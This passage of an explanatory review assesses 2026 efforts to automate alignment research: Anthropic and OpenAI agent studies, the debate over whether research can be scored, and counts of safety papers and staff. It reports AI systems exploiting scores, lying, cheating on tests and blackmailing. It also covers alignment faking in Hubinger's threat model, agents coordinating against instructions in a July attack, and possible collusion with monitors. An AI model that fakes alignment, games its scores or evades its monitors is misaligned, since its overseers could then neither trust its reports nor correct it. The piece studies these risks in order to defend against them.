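In another 30 runs, agents started from a human idea and did no better than agents that chose their own direction. Both groups began by reading the published literature, so this result doesn't show that human ideas are unnecessary. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used variations of one published technique.

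### A narrower title

The paper's first version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The revised version drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog now uses the revised title, but Anthropic's announcement still has the old wording.

The revision reports the same main results but describes them more cautiously. Methods first described as "preserving" general capability are now described as "largely preserving" it. The first version also said that an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible human, determines whether a fix works. The revision refers instead to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations", which is more accurate because AI judges grade some of the benchmarks and people chose all of them.

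The most ambitious part of the study tested whether a weaker model could align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap in a Petri audit covering the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

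Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. The comparison is misleading because Sonnet 5 optimized for the same audit that produced the 65% figure, while production training has to cover many other behaviours. The two models were also almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, so the trial provides little evidence about supervising a much stronger successor.

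### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it has built a more general assistant, reaching its goal of an automated research intern. It defines such an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. However, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. The tasks in OpenAI's definition are longer, at a few days each, and agents needed more steering as tasks got more complex. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome.

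An intern works under direction, so the agents' need for help is consistent with the claim. But people at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and very little of what the agents write is high-level planning. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is later than the 2023 team's mid-2027 deadline for its whole plan.

### Research questions without a score

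*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions from two unpublished conference papers. One concerned the characters that language models adopt and how to control them, a topic closely related to alignment. The other concerned how to detect when a model that works with tables is given data unlike its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing power for each question. Each paper's original authors then graded the result like a conference submission.

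They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing environments. Their first hypotheses were also reasonable and resembled the authors' own. What went wrong was the judgment about what to do next:

- They rejected promising ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had planned at least 36 hours of exploration and stopped after five.
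- One agent tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal existed. The reviewer called this "proof by example".
- AI reviewers pointed out many of the same flaws as the human experts, but listed them alongside minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research.
- Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although their own reviews still recommended rejection.

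Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar problems. But two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. They may also have preferred their own approach. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, which they disclose as a possible bias. The experiment left out Anthropic's strongest models. Still, the graders' complaints are specific enough that bias probably doesn't fully account for them.

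A larger experiment later in 2026 showed a similar pattern. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports that agents produced 936 studies in 12 weeks, on broad themes chosen by people. Only 20% introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of human papers. Two AI judges rated the agents' papers higher than human ones for experimental rigour (9.02 against 7.00 out of 10) but lower for novelty (7.05 against 7.45), according to *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT. The rigour score deserves some doubt, because running the agents' code revealed flaws that AI reviewers had missed when they read only the text.

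### What a trusted score provides

In the Anthropic experiments, an agent could find a good method without good judgment by trying 150 ideas, most of them poor, and keeping the one with the highest score. Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments could make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth trying.

This works only if the score is right, because a search finds errors in the score as readily as it finds good methods. In April, people were able to notice and disqualify the exploits because the task had correct answers and they understood what a legitimate solution looked like. Anthropic says it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and it expects the bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing ideas to evaluating them.

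*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates running experiments, making particular systems more aligned, and the conceptual work of deciding what to aim for and how to measure it. The April study automated the first type, and the August study automated mostly the second. In both studies, people did the conceptual work when they designed the score.

### The dispute over scoring alignment research

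Leike, a co-author of the April study, had argued in *Alignment is not solved* that alignment research can be automated because enough of it can be scored. PGR measures progress on oversight and weak-to-strong training, automated audits measure how aligned a production model is, and automated attacks measure how well developers can control one. Agents could compensate for a lack of taste by trying many things, filtering the results and replicating the most interesting ones several times. Leike says his team spends very little of its research time on decisions that depend on taste, so automating the engineering would help a great deal even if people kept making those decisions.

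He also thinks the target is modest, because developers only need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. They could read and understand its work, since it would be working at a human level in their own field. The April study offers some support, as understanding and checking the agents' methods took the researchers far less time than inventing them would have.

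*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, disputes that scores can be relied on this much. Its argument doesn't assume that agents sabotage the research. Developers can measure only proxies for alignment, such as behaviour in an audit, so someone has to judge what each result implies about a model in real use. Someone then has to combine many results into an estimate of whether the next model is safe, and no program can check that estimate.

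Results from different papers are hard to combine because they can share a mistake, even when every paper has an excellent score. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the next model is misaligned, and each of ten favourable papers halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. If all ten rest on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, they may provide no more evidence than one paper, which leaves the chance at 33% or higher.

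Agents built on the same model are especially likely to share mistakes. This weakens Leike's proposal to replicate results, since further runs by the same model would catch one-off mistakes but might repeat an error of judgment. Training on human approval could make this worse, because the errors that remain would mostly be ones reviewers overlook. In many sciences, later work exposes such errors, but in alignment research, developers might discover one only after releasing a misaligned model.

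A commenter on Leike's post adds that nobody can isolate and check the judgment in a project, because it enters every step. The results of Kirgis and colleagues support this objection. The agents spent little time choosing data and deciding to drop a hypothesis, but those decisions ruined both papers. The share of time spent on judgment is therefore a poor guide to its importance.

Leike's case is strong for the large part of alignment research that consists of improving a known metric, and agents already do some of this work well. The objection is stronger for deciding whether to trust one generation of models to align the next, and the 2023 plan depends on that decision. People could make that decision while they understand the evidence, but the plan was meant to keep working after they stop understanding it.

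Some of this disagreement can be tested. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* proposes that one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, also with AI help, tries to find them. It also suggests giving agents the notes and code from finished projects too recent to be in their training data, and comparing how they continue the work with what the human researchers did. Both tests would measure judgment on problems where the right answer is already known.

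## Comparing progress and effort across the three jobs

Published counts of alignment research don't separate work on oversight, generalization and validation, so they give only a rough idea of how evenly effort is divided among the three.

### Counting papers, people and grants

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, placing each in a single category. The largest categories were human feedback (31 papers), interpretability (19), robustness to unusual inputs (10) and safety evaluations (9).

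The human feedback category includes both debate and weak-to-strong training, so it combines oversight with part of generalization. Validation is spread across several categories. There are 19 papers on interpretability and one on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study them. Adding the papers on honesty and power-seeking raises the total from 20 to 26, and adding safety evaluations, which test mainly for dangerous abilities, raises it to 35. Validation therefore received less attention than human feedback by the narrowest count and more by the broadest.

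*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) covers far more papers. It used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts of 55,794 papers accepted at three large machine learning conferences since 2019, and classified 2,328 as AI safety. This count has no category for generalization either, and it leaves out preprints and company posts, where much of the research on all three jobs appears.

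Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* is the best source on staffing, with estimates of how many people work full-time in each research area. The table lists the categories closest to each job.

| What was counted | Oversight | Generalization | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company papers, 2022–2024 | 31 on human feedback, including weak-to-strong training | No category | 19 on interpretability, 1 on model organisms |
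| Conference papers, 2019–2026 | 164 on scalable oversight | No category | 657 on interpretability, 5 on model organisms |
| Full-time staff, 2025 | 1–10 on AI supervising AI, no estimate for debate | 2–20 on weak-to-strong training, 10–50 on emergent misalignment | 100–200 on reverse engineering models, 50–100 on sparse autoencoders and similar tools |

Interpretability has four times as many conference papers as scalable oversight, but this probably overstates the difference in attention. Another 457 papers are about alignment training, and some may deal with oversight or generalization. Much interpretability research also has little to do with auditing. Arb Research's list for reverse engineering, for example, includes a paper on how language models do addition.

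The staff estimates are rough, since Arb Research spent only about two hours on each area. The areas also overlap, and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* appears under both weak-to-strong generalization and AI supervising AI. A separate category, "iterative alignment", covers the everyday work of training models to behave better, and Arb Research estimates that more than 500 staff work on it "in some sense". Most of that work relies on grading outputs, so counting it as oversight would make oversight the largest of the three jobs.

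Grant funding gives yet another ranking. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), which uses its author's own dataset, finds only about $1 million in itemized grants for interpretability. The largest share, $326.1 million, went to field-building, such as fellowships and new funds, which can support any of the three jobs. Grant totals exclude what companies spend on their own researchers, so they are a poor measure of the total effort on interpretability.

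Companies have commercial reasons to prefer some of this work. Delaney and colleagues point out that human feedback makes products more useful as well as safer, but they expected companies to have little additional incentive to study model organisms. Anthropic's later auditing games suggest that companies may do such research anyway, though papers on it remain rare at conferences.

Oversight may have received less work than its results justify. Ryan Greenblatt told Transformer that basic scalable oversight methods had worked better than he expected, but less effort had gone into developing them than he had hoped. OpenAI had planned to do all three jobs in one team, but Arb Research found no named successor to that team and no public alignment agenda at the company in 2025.

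### Results side by side

A job with few papers may still have good results, so the next table compares the three jobs by what researchers have achieved in increasingly realistic settings.

| Job | Best small experiment | Best evidence from realistic training | Used on leading models | Would developers notice a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Debate raised judges' macro-F1 by about 14 to 16 points over consultancy in three of five model pairs | Debate closed 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on ground truth, in mathematics | Programs that check answers, reward models and model judges | Often on checkable tasks; on fuzzy tasks, only if people read the outputs and recognize the errors |
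| Generalization | A method invented by AI agents reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.94 on a new mathematics task | One of the agents' methods made no measurable difference to Claude Sonnet 4 | Targeted examples of good conduct and inoculation prompting | Only in situations that they think to test |
| Validation | Three of four teams found a planted objective | Two auditing tools did worst or second worst on small models with the most realistic training | Automated audits, monitors that read the model's reasoning, and some interpretability | Not from the audit itself, because a clean report can mean a sound model or a missed problem |

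The numbers in different rows measure different things, so they can't be compared directly, but the results can be compared by how well they hold up under more realistic training. Oversight results hold up best, since debate still helped when a capable policy had plenty of opportunity to exploit the judge, although a program could have graded the problems used.

Of the three jobs, generalization has the highest score in a small experiment and the sharpest drop afterwards. The drop makes progress on generalization look worse than it is, because weak-to-strong training is only one part of the job. Anthropic's targeted examples did change how leading models behaved in its test scenarios, although nobody could have predicted from theory how far the change would spread.

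Validation is in some ways the most mature of the three. Developers audit every major model, and bad results in internal tests have delayed a release. But its accuracy is the least certain, because nobody knows how often audits miss a goal that arose in ordinary training. This uncertainty affects the other two jobs, because on tasks without ground truth, developers need some form of validation to find out whether their oversight and generalization methods have worked.

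### Weak links and shared blind spots

If one weak job can spoil the whole pipeline, the average strength of the three is a poor measure of how well the pipeline works. Excellent grading doesn't help much if the model behaves well only where it expects to be graded. An audit that correctly rejects every model prevents harm but doesn't give the developer a model to use.

In other respects, the jobs can replace each other. Better oversight lets people grade more tasks, so fewer depend on generalization. A good audit can catch bad behavior that graders rewarded by mistake. In these cases, progress on one job gives researchers more time to work on the others.

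How much time depends on whether the checks miss the same things. Suppose 1,000 harmful habits would arise over many training runs if nobody intervened. Assisted graders miss 20% of them, tests of how the training generalizes miss 30%, and the final audit misses 50%. If the checks are independent, the number that gets past all of them is

1,000 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 30

Every improvement helps. An audit that missed only 25% would reduce the number to 15.

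If the checks fail together, so that every habit the graders miss also gets past the other two, 200 habits remain and the better audit makes no difference. The real number is probably somewhere in between. If no check can detect 100 of the habits, and the checks are independent for the other 900, about 110 get through. Each check still misses as many as before, so a developer who measured them one at a time would have no reason to expect 110 instead of 30.

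Before training, Zhou's three judges, which came from different developers, all accepted the same wrong answer 43.8% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have done so about 24% of the time.

Using models from different developers therefore doesn't guarantee independent checks. Checks that use different kinds of evidence may be more independent. This is the main argument for interpretability in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, adapted from an internal document in late 2025. Hubinger argues that a more capable model can get better at acting aligned during a test, but not clearly better at doing so without thinking about the test. If so, interpretability could catch some of what behavioural tests miss, which would help justify its large share of the research despite its mixed practical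 record so far.

### How near a working pipeline is

Leike is the most optimistic of the researchers who have discussed the whole plan. In early 2025 he wrote an internal memo because the new reasoning models made him nervous. Several of these models lied, cheated on tests or were willing to blackmail people. A year later, in *Alignment is not solved*, he wrote that the memo had not aged well and that an automated alignment researcher was "in sight".

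His judgment rests on three premises: that simple interventions have kept misbehaviour under control while reinforcement learning expanded; that the step from current models to a human-level researcher will be gradual, so developers can adjust their safeguards along the way; and that people will be able to understand that researcher's work.

To support the second premise, he points to how much of his team's work Claude already did. By the end of 2025, it was writing almost all of the research code, running standard experiments mostly by itself and reading most of the transcripts. In an informal poll, managers of Anthropic's alignment teams said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep these tools. This shows that the tools were valuable, but it also implies that the managers valued their staff much more.

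Hubinger agrees that current models are mostly well aligned and calls automating alignment research "a very good plan". But he thinks researchers have faced only the easy versions of oversight and generalization. People can usually check what a model did by reading the transcript, and the misaligned characters seen so far have been easy to recognize because they wrote down their bad intentions.

The possibility that worries him most is training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. He reasons as follows:

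1. Such tasks reward a model for acquiring resources and influence.
2. With enough of this training, the model becomes a coherent agent with long-term goals of its own, instead of playing a character it learned in pretraining.
3. Most agents of this kind would benefit from pretending to be aligned, so that training leaves their goals alone.
4. Once a model does this, rewards based on results no longer correct its goals.

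At the start of 2024, Hubinger put the chance that this would be catastrophic at 20–25%. He considered it the least tested of his concerns because developers had done little training of this kind. By contrast, he lowered his estimate for misalignment from pretraining alone to 1–5%, down from 5–10%.

He also gives reasons not to leave the hard problems to automated researchers. People will probably still be doing much of the work when those problems arise, and aligning automated researchers may require solving some of them first. Without earlier work on the problems, people also won't be able to tell how well the automated researchers are doing.

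The researchers Transformer quoted in 2026 disagree about what would be enough. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He argues that models learn human values from human text, and that developers can tolerate many failures because no new model will suddenly give its owner a decisive advantage. Dalrymple's much lower estimate of the risk of extinction doesn't assume any further progress on alignment.

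Greenblatt thinks the outcome depends heavily on effort, and that international coordination and large investments in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, believes that safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. He thinks they would have to make their systems millions of times safer to meet the standards people accept for nuclear reactors.

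*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, a March 2026 blog post, rejects the idea that current alignment is good enough for AI to take over the rest of the work. According to the post, alignment is improving, but not fast enough to keep up with what people entrust to the models. Further progress would require many rounds of experiments on honesty, monitoring and groups of agents, and developers can't wait for AI to do this because they are already using it for more important work.

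In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. A safety case is a higher standard than a good audit score because it has to explain why the score can be trusted. The 2025 sketch of a safety case based on debate has many untested premises, which indicates that the field is still far from meeting this standard.

### The same observations, read differently

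These authors mostly agree on the facts about current models. They disagree about what those facts imply.

Leike and Hubinger say people can still supervise models, while *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* says the field has arguably passed the point where human supervision is reliable and scalable enough to ensure safety. Both views can be right. Hubinger acknowledges that some transcripts are so long that people need a model's help to review them, but he thinks the difficulty is their length, not their content. Volume alone can make supervisors dependent on other models well before any single action is too hard to understand.

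The blog post presents this dependence as good news, because models have been able to monitor other models without much sign of scheming or collusion. That reading was reasonable in March, but it looks weaker after the July attack on Hugging Face, which showed that groups of agents can coordinate against their instructions. Those agents were not acting as monitors, though, so the incident doesn't show that monitors would collude with the models they watch.

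Leike and Hubinger also interpret Anthropic's success against blackmail differently. Leike sees it as evidence that developers can manage misalignment as training expands. Hubinger would expect the same success even if alignment were very hard, because the behaviour was easy to detect and test for. GPT-6 Astra's less revealing written reasoning gave his view some support in September, since it means developers may already be losing one of the things that made the earlier problems easy.

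Hubinger proposes training model organisms on long tasks that reward gaining power, to test his main concern before it appears in practice. Leike's optimism would be much better founded if these models didn't develop hidden goals even under strong pressure. If they did, researchers would have realistic cases to test their audits on.
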